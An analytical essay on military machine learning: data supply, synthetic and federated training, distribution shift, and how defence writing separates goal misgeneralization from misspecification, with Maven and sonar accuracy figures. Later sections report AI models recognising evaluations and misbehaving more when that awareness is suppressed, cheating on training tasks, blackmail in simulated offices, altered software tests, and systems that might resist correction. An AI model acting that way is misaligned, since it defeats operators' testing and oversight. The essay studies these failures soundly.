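Ukraine built its collection around a system that already gathered footage from across the front. Most armed forces have no such system. Vasankari concludes from six studies that the main constraint on military AI is the "data ecosystem", by which he means the people, rules and software that turn sensor recordings into material engineers can use. He describes a loop in which sensors collect data, specialists select and annotate it, engineers train and evaluate a model, units use the model, and their experience returns as new data. If any stage fails, the model stops improving, however good the algorithm.

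Vasankari and three colleagues studied the hunt for naval mines. A side-scan sonar makes pictures of the seabed from echoes, and an operator decides whether a shape is a mine. They obtained 1,299 of these pictures from the Finnish Navy, taken in the cluttered waters of the Baltic, each showing a mine, a mine-like object, a rock or a wreck. They trained two older kinds of classifier from scratch and adapted three neural networks that had already been trained on other images. They split the pictures into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

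No single model did well, so they combined several in a *mixture of experts*. For each picture *x*, a small extra network gives every model *i* a weight Gᵢ(x), according to how reliable that model tends to be on pictures of that sort. The combined answer is the weighted sum of the models' answers Eᵢ(x):

y = Σ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The best mixture reached 73.29% accuracy on an easier version of the task that put mines and mine-like objects in one class. It therefore got roughly 350 of the 1,299 pictures wrong, and Vasankari judged the models too unreliable for operational use.

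He blames the low score on the data. There were few pictures, software had already processed them and reduced their resolution, and they gave only a rough position for each object. The test and training pictures came from the same collection, so distribution shift is an unlikely explanation for the score, which fits his view that the supply of data was the problem. The experiment does not show how much better pictures would raise the score, since some rocks may look like mines in any sonar image.

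Navy operators had labelled the objects in their ordinary work, but their systems were not designed to save that work in a form suited to training. This shortage therefore had little to do with the secrecy or rarity of war. Better software could save the original image with the operator's label, and a navy could install it in peacetime.

Vasankari found a similar waste when he spent ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025. Drone pilots' stations could record video, but he was told that nobody made coordinated use of it afterwards. Only a few companies told him they concentrated on collecting field data. He calls his analysis largely speculative because companies were guarded about the subject. If he was right, Ukraine closed part of the gap he described within about a year by opening Avengers Labs in 2026.

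### Simulated images and simulated battles

Engineers can create synthetic images of things they cannot photograph. They build a three-dimensional model of a tank, and a program produces pictures of it from thousands of angles, in snow, in smoke or under netting. The program can label each picture automatically because it set the tank's position. Engineers can also use text-to-image generators. Synthetic images made this way have already helped models detect military vehicles when few real images were available.

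The difficulty is that a drawn tank differs from a photographed one in texture, sensor noise and many other small ways, and a detector may come to rely on features that only the drawings have. Learning theory gives a limit on the damage. In simplified form,

error on real images ≤ error on synthetic images + distance between the two kinds of image + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error that any one model could achieve on both kinds. A million more drawings can reduce the first term on the right. They leave the distance as it was unless they also look more real. Engineers often vary the light, colours and backgrounds at random, in the hope that reality will fall somewhere within the range. This helps with whatever they thought of varying, but an enemy's new camouflage may not be on their list.

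High scores on artificial data can also mislead a buyer. Vasankari notes that other sonar studies report better accuracy than his 73%, but on cleaner or synthetic data. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in other ways too. Still, a navy that hunts mines in the Baltic should give more weight to his result, which comes from there.

Simulated battles depart further from reality than simulated pictures. In another study, Vasankari used reinforcement learning to train simulated warships to fight three against three on a map of the Baltic. The map had 100 × 100 squares, each about 2.7 nautical miles wide, and each turn lasted 15 minutes. With one of the two methods he tried, the ships learned tactics that he found sensible, such as hiding among islands while others moved out to track the enemy. A commander could use these as suggestions, but a map this coarse leaves out most of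 what happens between two ships in 15 minutes, and the enemy ships came from the same simulation.

Vasankari also co-wrote a review of 20 uses of reinforcement learning to support defence decisions. Nearly all the projects had built their own simulators, and none had put a system into service. Ender's Foundry is meant to tie simulators more closely to development and operations, which should let engineers correct a simulator when it doesn't match real events. The corrections will require records of real operations, so simulation can reduce the need for field data but not eliminate it.

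### Borrowing from general models

Transfer learning works because much of what a model learns is not specific to one task. A network trained on millions of ordinary photographs has learned to pick out edges, textures and shapes, which also appear in images of tanks. Engineers keep most of the network, replace the last part that names the objects, and train the network a little further on military images. Some newer models learn these general features from unlabelled images, and Vasankari reports that they then need only a fraction of the labelled data older methods needed.

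The approach is already common at the front. Every company he met in Ukraine that was developing automatic tracking and engagement relied on YOLO ("You Only Look Once") or perhaps a close relative, tuned for a particular job such as hitting enemy drones. YOLO finds and names all the objects in an image in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video.

Adapting a pretrained model works less well when the new images are unlike those it first learned from. A drone's daylight camera produces something close to an ordinary photograph, but a sonar image is a map of echoes, full of noise and acoustic shadows. The three adapted networks in the Finnish study performed poorly on sonar images despite their pretraining. The small, blurry dataset was probably part of the reason, so the study can't show how much the unfamiliar kind of image contributed.

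*Few-shot learning* goes further and tries to recognise a new class from a handful of examples. In one common method, a pretrained network *f* turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar objects get similar lists. Given *K* photographs of a new missile launcher, the system averages their lists to get a typical launcher,

c = (1/K) Σ f(xᵢ),

and assigns a later image to whichever class has the nearest average. Adding the launcher takes minutes, because nobody has to retrain the network. But five photographs taken from above on an open road will give an average that describes the road as well as the launcher. If the network never learned to register the details that separate this launcher from a civilian truck, their lists will be much the same and more photographs won't help.

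### Training together without sharing

Allies often have relevant data that they will not hand over. *Federated learning* lets them train one model anyway. Each country trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the adjusted numbers inside the model, called its weights. In the standard method, a central server averages them in proportion to each country's number of examples,

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ,

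and returns the result for another round. Here wₖ is country *k*'s version of the weights, nₖ is its number of examples, and *n* is the total. On Avengers Labs, by contrast, foreign models travel to data that Ukraine keeps in its own secure environment. A federated system has no common store of data, so it suits a group in which every member has secrets.

Vasankari proposes that allies use federated learning, in which each member trains a version of a model on its own data and the versions are averaged, to build general models for military use, because the commercial models they now depend on fit military needs poorly. The main technical obstacle is that the members' data differ. If one navy contributes 9,000 sonar images from warm, clear water and Finland contributes 1,000 from the Baltic, Finland's version gets a tenth of the weight, and the average may work less well in the Baltic than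 a model trained only on Finnish data. A survey that Vasankari co-wrote describes several responses, including penalising local versions that differ too much from the shared one and training a separate model for each group of members with similar data. Grouping reduces the influence of dissimilar data on Finland's model, but it also leaves that model with fewer images to learn from.

The members also need secure networks and common standards. If two navies disagree about what counts as a mine-like object, averaging their models will produce a model that reflects that disagreement. And if no ally has recorded a particular weapon, federated learning cannot make up for the missing data.

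### One war as a sample of the next

The main objection to this programme is that data from one front, season and enemy may not represent the next war. Ukraine's drones filmed the frames over Ukrainian territory and against Russian forces. The ministry's list of targets does not include ships. A model trained on these frames could do well in every test on the platform and badly in a war over islands. Vasankari notes that changes in weather, sensors and deception can make a model fail, and all three could differ in such a war.

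How much this matters depends on which war a country is preparing for. Seasonal change is probably the smallest problem with Ukraine's data, since the war has lasted through several winters and the Brave1 collection deliberately covers varied weather. Denmark is probably preparing for a war with Russia, whose vehicles would also be largely familiar from the data, though Russian crews may have changed their habits by then. An American planner preparing for a war in the western Pacific would gain much less from five million frames of tanks and trenches.

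Supporters can reply that general models need less local data. A network trained on images of every climate, including jungle, needs only enough local images to learn what is peculiar to this enemy in this jungle. That may take hundreds of images where an older method needed many thousands. Vasankari agrees that tuning a pretrained model generally beats building a narrow one, provided the army has the expertise, the infrastructure and some data from the field in question.

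The reply is persuasive for cameras and common vehicles, although general models still make errors under distribution shift. It is weaker for sonar and radar, and it does not help much with predicting an enemy's decisions, because photographs do not record them.

A pretrained model also needs as much local data for testing as any other model. Measuring an accuracy of about 95% to within two percentage points takes about 460 labelled images (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05/0.02²). Measuring it separately for ten combinations of terrain and weather takes about 4,600. An army could update its detector within days using 50 images from a new front and still have to wait for enough labelled images to measure the updated model's accuracy.

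## The view that a wrong learned goal is a separate failure

Fresh data and quick updates can restore a lost skill, but they may not correct a wrong learned goal. Suppose engineers retrain the hypothetical radar-hunting drone, which has learned to chase transmitters, on 50 runs modelled on a new front. If the radar is transmitting in every run, chasing transmitters still earns the full reward, so the drone may learn to fly better but keep the same goal. Runs with silent radars would help, but someone would have to suspect the fault before asking for them.

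Defence analysts came to treat these as separate failures, but only late and without distinguishing them clearly. In 2021, two CSET briefs distinguished systems that malfunction on unfamiliar inputs from systems whose designers gave them a poor objective. Goal misgeneralization fits neither category well, because the objective is correct and the system stays competent. From 2025, several texts on weapons and national security named it, but most of their examples describe other failures.

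### Robustness and specification in 2021

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET brief for policymakers, sorts AI failures into three groups. In a failure of *robustness*, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause a malfunction. In a failure of *specification*, the system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of *assurance*, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

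They classify distribution shift under robustness. One of their scenarios, "phantom missile launches", concerns a fictional missile-defence system called Global Eye, which can fire interceptors by itself if it detects an enemy launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, and Global Eye classifies the glare as a series of launches and fires. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. This is a capability failure because Global Eye has the right task, and better recognition would have prevented the exchange.

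Two of the specification scenarios also begin with a change of conditions, although Arnold and Toner did not present them as distribution shift. In one, an overturned truck blocks the freeway as people flee a wildfire near Los Angeles. Navigation apps detect little traffic on the side roads and send drivers there, where the fire traps them. In the other, software that runs a utility's power plants earns huge profits in an unprecedented heat wave, but it adjusts the plants so rapidly that dozens of turbines fail. Both programs remain capable of what their designers asked for, which was finding clear roads and making profits, but the designers did not account for fire or wear on the turbines.

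CSET had already described systems that stay competent in new conditions and do harm, but its brief blamed the objective in these cases. Arnold and Toner wrote that machine-learning systems implement their designers' instructions and can only follow the rules they are given. The transmitter-chasing drone is a counterexample, because its designers gave it the right rule and it learned a different one.

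Their general definition of a specification failure would still cover the drone, whose learned goal differs subtly from the one its designers intended. The failure also fits under robustness because it appears when the inputs become unfamiliar, and Shah and colleagues later classed goal misgeneralization as a specific form of robustness failure. The classification matters because it can affect which repair engineers try. If they treated the failure as one of specification, they might rewrite a correct reward. If they treated it as one of robustness, they might add more kinds of weather and terrain to the training runs, which would help only if some of the new runs contained silent radars.

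### Between the objective and the behavior

CSET returned to the subject in December 2021 with a brief on specification alone, *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021). It described three levels at which one can state what a system is for. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The *design specification* is what they write into the system, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or misplacing the mug. The *revealed specification* is how the robot behaves in the real world.

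Applied to the radar-hunting drone, the three levels look like this:

| Failure | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misspecification** | Reach radars | Reach the strongest transmitter | Flies to the decoy |
| **Capability failure** | Reach radars | Reach radars | Circles until it runs out of fuel |
| **Goal misgeneralization** | Reach radars | Reach radars | Flies to the decoy |

Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and the design. In goal misgeneralization, the design matches the ideal, but the revealed behavior departs from the design. A capability failure produces the same gap. Comparing the three levels can therefore show that the designers wrote the right objective, but not whether the drone pursued that objective and failed or pursued a different one.

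Rudner and Toner recognised that the revealed specification typically differs from the other two. They attributed this to the difficulty of finding a good design specification, for three reasons: simple equations capture complex aims badly, machines struggle to learn even simple objectives that take time or many decisions to reach, and systems meet situations that nobody foresaw. The last two reasons could have led them to consider a system that learns the wrong goal from a correct objective, but they treated both as obstacles to writing the objective and attributed wrong aims to the imperfect proxies that designers choose. They did allow that a system with a well-specified objective may "fail in some way that is not related to specification". Goal misgeneralization would belong in that category, but they did not name it.

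One of their examples shows how close the two failures can be. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. After several months, engineers discovered that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner correctly called this misspecification, because the training signal rewarded resemblance to past hires. If Amazon had instead used flawless ratings of ability, but every strong candidate in the pool happened to be a man, the tool might still have learned to favour men. It would then have learned a wrong goal from a correct signal, so far as a tool that only rates résumés can have a goal.

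The brief closes by suggesting that, for any use of machine learning, policymakers ask what objective somebody has specified and what perverse behavior optimizing for it could encourage. An official who asked the drone's makers these questions would be reassured to learn that the objective is to reach radars and that reaching a decoy earns no reward, but the drone would still fly to the decoy.

AI researchers had drawn the missing distinction by then. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) called the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intentions *outer alignment*. When training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, that objective also has to match the one used in training, and the paper called this problem *inner alignment*. Leaving the case out of a short brief for officials was still reasonable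 in 2021. The work was theoretical, the video-game demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues were only just appearing, and Rudner and Toner observed that the vast majority of machine-learning systems then in use did narrow, well-defined tasks.

### The term reaches writing on weapons

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, separates problems of aim from problems of reliability in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI catastrophes. The primer lists "alignment, specification gaming" and "robustness" as different technical challenges. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning the specified reward in a way the designers did not want. The list has no entry for a wrong goal learned from a correct reward.

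The earliest text found that applies goal misgeneralization to weapons is *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper from February 2025. It responds to a draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Colijn and Podar thought the draft relied too heavily on testing and human control. Earlier cases may exist in the growing literature on advanced AI written for governments, which includes *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan for the US State Department.

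Colijn and Podar list nine risks. One is *degradation*, the loss of accuracy when the world changes and nobody retrains the model, for instance after soldiers change their uniforms. Reward hacking is another, and goal misgeneralization, the pursuit of an unintended objective in new or slightly different situations, is a third. The list therefore separates a wrong learned goal from both lost accuracy and a poor objective. They cite Shah and colleagues for the definition of goal misgeneralization, and Rudner and Toner for specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which was published the same month and concerns advanced AI in general, cites the same sources for both ideas. It adds that one system can have both faults, with an imperfect objective that also generalizes badly.

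The white paper's example of goal misgeneralization is a surveillance drone ordered to identify and track enemy movements. It begins to follow aid convoys, "interpreting them as 'suspicious'", and so neglects real threats. As written, this could be plain misclassification, in which the drone is tracking the enemy as ordered but mistakes aid lorries for military ones. It would be goal misgeneralization only if the drone could tell the two apart and followed the convoys anyway, perhaps because every column of vehicles in its training data belonged to the enemy and it learned to follow columns.

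Their example of reward hacking may be closer to goal misgeneralization. A system is tasked with reducing the gunfire that sensors detect in a conflict zone, and it starts attacking building sites and fireworks. If the sensors count fireworks as gunfire, the system is getting reward that its designers never meant to give, so the objective is at fault. If the sensors don't, attacking fireworks brings no reward, and the system has learned to attack loud noises because they occurred together with gunfire in training. The objective would still be poor in that case, since an enemy can be present without shooting, so the system would have both faults.

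Browne and Bailey (2025) make a different division in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a June 2025 proposal for judging whether military AI is ready for use. Armed forces commonly rate new technology on a nine-point scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They propose five further criteria, including *justified confidence*, or evidence that a system performs reliably, and *alignment*, or whether it pursues what commanders intend. They rank alignment as arguably the most important, because a misaligned system can become an "active liability". Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that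 waits over an area before attacking, which must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorization.

Browne and Bailey make alignment and reliability separate gates, so a system can pass one and fail the other. But their alignment gate also covers biased analysis and the false statements that language models invent, many of which are lapses of skill. They do not ask whether a wrong goal came from the objective or from what the system learned. A system would probably pass the alignment gate if extensive testing revealed no violation of its constraints, so the transmitter-chasing drone would pass as long as the radars on the test range were switched on.

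### An unreliable system and a misaligned one

The fullest statement of the view is *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu published in March 2026. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" in a strategy that did not define the term. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office keeps a lexicon that defines alignment as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in what they do. CNAS uses a narrower sense, in which an aligned system pursues the intended objective.

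The paper begins with ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. After such incidents, engineers can find the fault in conventional software by tracing its explicit rules, but they cannot do this with a large neural network, whose behavior emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

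CNAS calls alignment a "separate but related problem" to general reliability. Its example of specification gaming is a robotic arm that learned from human ratings. Instead of grasping an object, the arm moved its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like success to the people watching. CNAS defines goal misgeneralization essentially as the researchers do and uses their example, a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin.

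CNAS shares the concern of Ngo and colleagues that greater capability can make a misaligned system's results worse, and counts this as a difference from unreliability. If *p* is the chance that a system achieves whatever it is aiming at, and *V* is what that achievement is worth to its operators, the expected result is

*p* × *V*.

If further training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the effect depends on the drone's target. If the drone aims at a radar worth 10 points, the expected result improves from 5 to 9. If it aims at a transmitter on a hospital roof, which its operators would value at −50, the result falls from −25 to −45. If it aims at a decoy in an empty field, the improvement makes no difference, because the operators lose the drone and gain nothing either way. CNAS is therefore right to say only that better capabilities "might worsen outcomes".

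The paper also argues that tests can miss a wrong goal, because the system appears to behave correctly as long as the wrong goal leads to the same actions as the right one. Tests can also miss a lost skill, for example when a detector is tested only in clear weather. But varying the tests is more likely to reveal a lost skill than a wrong goal. A trial in snow may show that the drone cannot fly in snow, whereas its wrong goal would go undetected in every kind of weather if the radars kept transmitting.

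Large language models add a further difficulty because they can sometimes recognise a test. On some evaluations of misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Good test results for such a model may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in use. A vehicle detector or a simple drone cannot recognise a test, so the finding does not apply to every military system.

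CNAS also argues that the errors of a misaligned system are more likely to compound. Suppose software plans fuel deliveries for 100 days. If each day's delivery is wrong by about 10 tonnes in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 100 tonnes (√100 × 10). If the software sends 10 tonnes too little every day because it is pursuing some other aim, the shortfall reaches 1,000 tonnes. The contrast is weakened by the fact that lost skill can also produce consistent errors. A detector that cannot recognize tanks in snow, for example, will miss them all winter. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may counteract attempts to correct it. That would be a real difference, but it is more plausible for a language model that can reason about its operators than for a drone following a signal.

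### Whether war exposes a hidden goal

CNAS suggests that misalignment may be more likely in national security than elsewhere. Conflict is full of friction, deception and rapid change, so systems meet more out-of-distribution situations, where unnoticed misalignment is more likely to surface. An enemy trying to disrupt the system makes this even more likely.

On this account, war reveals a goal that the system already had, though new conditions alone would not always reveal it. Radars still transmit in snow and smoke, so a drone that had learned to target transmitters instead of radars could operate in a winter very unlike its training without the wrong goal making any difference. An enemy is more dangerous than the weather because he has his own reasons to switch radars off and set up decoys, and would do so without knowing what the drone had learned.

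The most relevant evidence in the paper is an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. After standard safety training, the models appeared aligned on prompts similar to those used in that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. CNAS fears that corrections might fail to carry over to war in the same way. However, the models had learned to misbehave by exploiting flawed rewards, so the experiment concerns misspecification more than goal misgeneralization, and it did not involve combat. CNAS acknowledges that only limited research has examined whether military settings make misaligned behavior more likely.

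Two more of the paper's reasons apply only to language models. Stories in the training data can influence a model's behavior, so stories about a military AI turning on its operators might make such behavior slightly more likely in a defence system. Commercial developers also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas armed forces need them to withhold secrets, deceive an enemy and support the use of force. A commercial model that refused to help plan a deception would be pursuing the goals its developers intended, but its military users would want something else. That conflict is neither goal misgeneralization nor a loss of skill.

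When military writers took up the term, there was little evidence that goal misgeneralization mattered in general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treated it as a cause of misalignment distinct from misspecification and noted that researchers had observed it in narrow systems, but found little evidence that it was then a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose ones. The more recent findings in *Off Target*, on blackmail in simulated offices, invented citations and altered software tests, show that language models can behave badly in several ways, but not that a correct reward produced a wrong goal in any of those cases.

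### Examples that fit another failure

CNAS was not the first to present the idea to a national-security audience. Its report cites a January 2026 Lawfare article by Matteo Pistillo for the claim that misalignment adds to the problems of unreliability. A month later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank whose work includes the risks of AI in nuclear command, published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a list of seven warning signs that people might be losing control of an AI system. It defines goal misgeneralization as the "competent pursuit of unintended objectives" and lists it separately from gradual drift in a model's behavior. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an undated memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as ways that software for recommending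 targets could fail.

Their definitions are sound, but their examples fit less well.

| Source | Example of goal misgeneralization | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Colijn and Podar | A surveillance drone follows aid convoys | Capability failure |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | A chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings flatters its users | Misspecification |
| CNAS | A system trained for tactical success ignores the risk of escalation | Misspecification |
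| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Software rewarded for following doctrine does badly against irregular tactics | Misspecification or capability failure |

The chatbot is the example that least fits goal misgeneralization, because it does what its reward encouraged. Its designers rewarded high ratings, and it learned to earn them through flattery, which would still work after release. It would be a case of goal misgeneralization if expert raters had marked down every false statement but the users in the training conversations had always happened to be right. Agreement and accuracy would then have earned the same reward, and a chatbot that had learned to agree would fail when a user was wrong.

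CNAS's example has the same flaw if "trained for tactical success" means that designers rewarded only tactical success. A system that won a battle by provoking a nuclear threat would receive the full reward. Suppose instead that the designers gave 1 point for taking a position and subtracted 10 if the enemy escalated, but the simulated enemy never escalated. A system that ignored escalation would then score as well in training as one that avoided it. In a real crisis, taking the position and provoking the enemy to escalate would earn 1 − 10 = −9 points. The reward would be correct, but the system would have learned only the part about taking positions. Such a case is easy to imagine because simulated enemies behave as their programmers expect.

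Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the danger of escalation as a separate kind of misalignment, caused by tactical optimization that gives too little weight to political consequences. Their example of goal misgeneralization, software that earns rewards for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine", is ambiguous. If the software faithfully applies the doctrine to an enemy whom the doctrine does not suit, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. If irregular tactics merely cause it to make mistakes, it has lost its skill. An example of a wrong learned goal would be software that always recommends massing forces because the doctrine happened to favour this in every training case.

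These misfits show that analysts can adopt the definition without applying it consistently. The category need not be empty, though, because a small change turns the chatbot and the tactical system into good examples. All four examples are hypothetical, so none is evidence that a fielded system has failed in this way.

Confusing misspecification with goal misgeneralization does not always matter. The differences CNAS draws between misalignment and unreliability apply whether the system was given a poor objective or learned the wrong one. A commander who knows that a system reliably pursues the wrong goal has reason not to make it more powerful in either case. Confusing misalignment with lost skill is more damaging, and some definitions encourage it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a system as misaligned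 whenever its behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its mundane example is a model that misunderstands the context and tells somebody to walk to a car wash. By that definition, a detector that misses tanks in snow is also misaligned, so the word no longer distinguishes a wrong goal from a simple mistake.

### The case for established safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, and her colleagues argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that military AI, including large general-purpose models, should first meet the standards that already apply to other defence systems. These standards rest on *risk thresholds*, the highest levels of risk that a society will accept, and on an assurance process that requires evidence that a system stays within them. They warn that current ways of judging the risks of general-purpose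 models are leading to a race to the bottom, which would harm the national security it is supposed to serve.

They support this by pointing out that American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing such risks at the height of the Cold War, while the United States was trying to stay ahead in an arms race. Competition with a rival is therefore a poor excuse for skipping the analysis. CNAS is more accommodating. It calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate, but warns that alignment will matter more.

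An advantage of a threshold is that an army can apply it without diagnosing why a weapon fails or having a theory of learned goals. Suppose an army will accept at most one wrongful strike in 10,000 engagements. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon meets this standard, testers need about 30,000 representative trials without a wrongful strike, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A strike on a hospital counts against the weapon whether it misclassified the hospital as a barracks or classified it correctly and attacked anyway. An army that cannot produce this evidence should not field the weapon.

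The deaths at Dhahran and the aircraft lost in 2003 are also reasons to start with reliability, since none of them involved a machine that had learned a wrong goal. Much writing on military AI doesn't use the idea. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue for new rules on the grounds of brittleness, drift after deployment and the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. None of the five risks in their summary is a wrong learned goal, and their proposal for closer oversight of such weapons doesn't depend on one.

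But the 30,000 trials show how the drone would behave in war only if they resemble the war. If the radars transmit in every trial, the transmitter-chasing drone could pass them all. Safety engineers try to avoid this by listing the ways a system could cause harm before they test it. An air-defence officer with no knowledge of machine learning might put "the enemy switches off his radar" on that list, and a single trial would then show the drone flying to a decoy. Engineers using established methods can therefore catch a wrong goal without classifying it as one, if somebody thinks of the situation that exposes it. A language model that advises on many subjects is harder to cover, because nobody can list every situation in which agreeing with a commander might mean failing to inform him.

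An enemy also makes it harder to express the danger as a rate, because once he learns what misleads a weapon, he can mislead it as often as he likes. This applies to lost skill as well as wrong goals. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system and paint patterns on school buses that make the system identify the buses as enemy vehicles. Analysts who trust the system order strikes that kill 140 children. Meeting a threshold on the test range would not have prevented these deaths.

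Anyone who has to repair a failed system will find it hard to avoid distinguishing between kinds of failure, because each needs a different repair. Established safety engineering requires identifying a fault's cause as well as its frequency. For the drone at the decoy, the possible causes include a weak sensor, a badly written reward, and training runs in which every radar was on. A team that knew only about robustness and specification might spend months on the first two.

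## How far performance falls in new conditions, and whether tests foresee it

Few published figures show how far the performance of military machine learning falls in new conditions. Most come from officials' remarks or journalists' interviews and leave out details that a test report would contain. In the best-known cases, performance fell by half or more.

### Wrong three times in four, with 90% confidence

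In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then tested on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, and was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence in its answers was 90%.

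The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so no one could tell from the test which change caused the drop in performance. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, similarly told the magazine that brittleness in general comes from having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

The article gives neither the program's accuracy before the change nor the number of images, which affects how precise the result is. If the program was right on 2 images out of 8, its true accuracy in the new conditions could plausibly be between 3% and 65%, whereas 100 out of 400 would narrow the range to between 21% and 29%. The number of answers the program could choose from also matters, because blind guessing among four equally common types of object would be right 25% of the time.

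Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. A classifier usually computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

confidence in class *k* = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier scores two classes 4.0 and 1.8, its confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e⁻²·²), or 90%. The formula only compares the scores and doesn't account for whether the image resembles the training data, so a missile seen from an unfamiliar angle can still produce a wide gap between the scores and therefore high confidence.

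A system is *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can often repair poor calibration by dividing the scores by a constant. They choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-back examples. Dividing by 2 would shrink the gap in this example from 2.2 to 1.1 and the confidence from 90% to 75%. But the held-back examples come from familiar conditions, and the right constant for a new sensor may be quite different.

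Uncertainty estimates can therefore fail when an army most needs them. Suppose a unit accepts any answer the software gives with more than 85% confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. In Simpson's test, most of the wrong answers would probably have been accepted without an analyst checking them. Lohn noted that some alarms for out-of-distribution inputs also rely on the model's confidence. Those alarms might have missed the change too.

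Even a good alarm helps only if the system can respond safely when it sounds. Lohn cited a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and has to decide whether to swerve. A drone that has lost contact with its operator is in much the same position.

### Project Maven from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven has a longer record. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System now displays those detections on a map alongside other intelligence. Much of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

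*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, says that more than half of the early software's detections in Somalia were wrong. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the markings on the screen flickered because the software judged each still frame separately, and that the analysts soon stopped using it. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), says the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. Weak models may explain errors like these better than distribution shift does.

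The same review reports a clearer case of shift, in which the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This was covariate shift, because the images changed but what counted as a person did not, and the change of background seems to have been enough to cause the drop. The review does not define success, so the 30% could mean that the models missed seven in ten people or that seven in ten detections were false alarms, which would create different problems for the soldiers who have to act on them.

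Snow had a similar effect on the search for tanks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites reports that in 2024 Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% of the time in snow. Air Force Times puts the figure for adverse conditions below 30% and adds that human analysts scored 84%. Maven was well behind people even in good weather. To tell why snow hurt Maven, one would need the analysts' score on the same snowy images. If their accuracy also halved, to 42%, the snow would have made tanks hard for anyone to see, but if it stayed near 80%, the fault would lie mainly in what the model had learned.

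A tool that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it catches things the analyst misses. Kraus writes that during an American raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Suppose analysts miss 16% of tanks, Maven misses 40%, and the misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6%. The true figure is probably higher, because a well-camouflaged tank is hard for both to spot.

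Software that finds tanks also raises false alarms, which the percentage of tanks found does not measure. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If an area of 500 square kilometres held 100 tanks and the software found 60 of them, it would also make 5,000 false detections at that rate, and only about one detection in 84 would be a tank. The US Army corps that used Maven to help Ukraine passed on 267 targets on its busiest day, so if that rate was typical, people must have rejected nearly everything the software marked.

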